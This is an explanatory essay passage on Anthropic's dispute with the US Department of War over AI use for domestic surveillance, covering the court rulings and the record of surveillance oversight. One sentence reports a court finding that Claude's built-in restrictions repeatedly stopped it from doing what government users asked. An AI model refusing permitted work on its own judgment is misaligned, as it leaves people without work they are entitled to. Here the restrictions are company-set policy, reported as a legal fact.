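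*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives Anthropic's argument. Amodei, the company's chief executive, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine such scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

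The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News.

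The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. If Parnell meant unlawful spying, a promise to obey the law rules it out. Amodei was worried about analysis that the law permits, which permission for "all lawful uses" would include. The department's strongest point is that the government should decide, because voters can remove a government that sets bad limits on surveillance but can't remove a company's chief executive. A supplier that can object during a military operation also creates a practical risk. Anthropic's best reply is that it did not ask to decide for everyone. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

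On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because his department relied on two laws.

In the first ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided largely in the company's favour on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The record showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the military had installed. It also showed that a senior official had told the company "we are very close here" in contract talks the day after the formal designation.

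In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also held that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed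 three major rulings for the government since 2018.

Both rulings concern how the government treated a supplier and leave open when it may use AI to analyse Americans' data. The contract was a weak safeguard even before the dispute. According to the district court, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Hegseth told the company he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

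### Safeguards that worked and safeguards that failed

Independent auditors with access to secret files have been among the most useful safeguards. The oversight board could check officials' claims of 54 successes against the case records, which neither journalists nor most members of Congress could do. But the board depends on the government it audits. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

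Changes to software and procedures also helped. Until 2021, a search of FBI files could include Section 702 data by default. The FBI then required agents to opt in to searching that data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Running fewer searches reduces the number of violations even if the error rate stays the same. If 2 percent of searches break the rules, 3 million searches produce 60,000 violations and 7,413 produce about 150.

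The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did less well. It uncovered and punished some violations, but it repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records for seven years before the public knew of it, without hearing an opposing lawyer who could have made the argument that succeeded in 2015. Ordinary courts could not help either while the programme was secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Four months later, Snowden's documents showed that one phone company had been handing over all its customers' records, which allowed some of those customers to sue.

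Legislators who rely on officials' answers can be misled. In a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false but could not lawfully say so. The NSA's internal controls also failed to catch some misuse. Its inspector general reported in 2013 that a dozen employees had deliberately misused its systems over the previous decade, some to spy on partners or former partners. Several cases came to light only because the employee confessed.

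Expiry dates have mixed results. They forced Congress to vote on Section 215 in 2015, and Congress let the section lapse in 2020. But surveillance under Section 702 can continue for nine months after the law expires. A stricter clause could end collection on the day of expiry and require agencies to delete the data. Such a clause would be harder to use in an international ban, because a state planning to cheat could prepare in secret and wait for the inspectors to leave.
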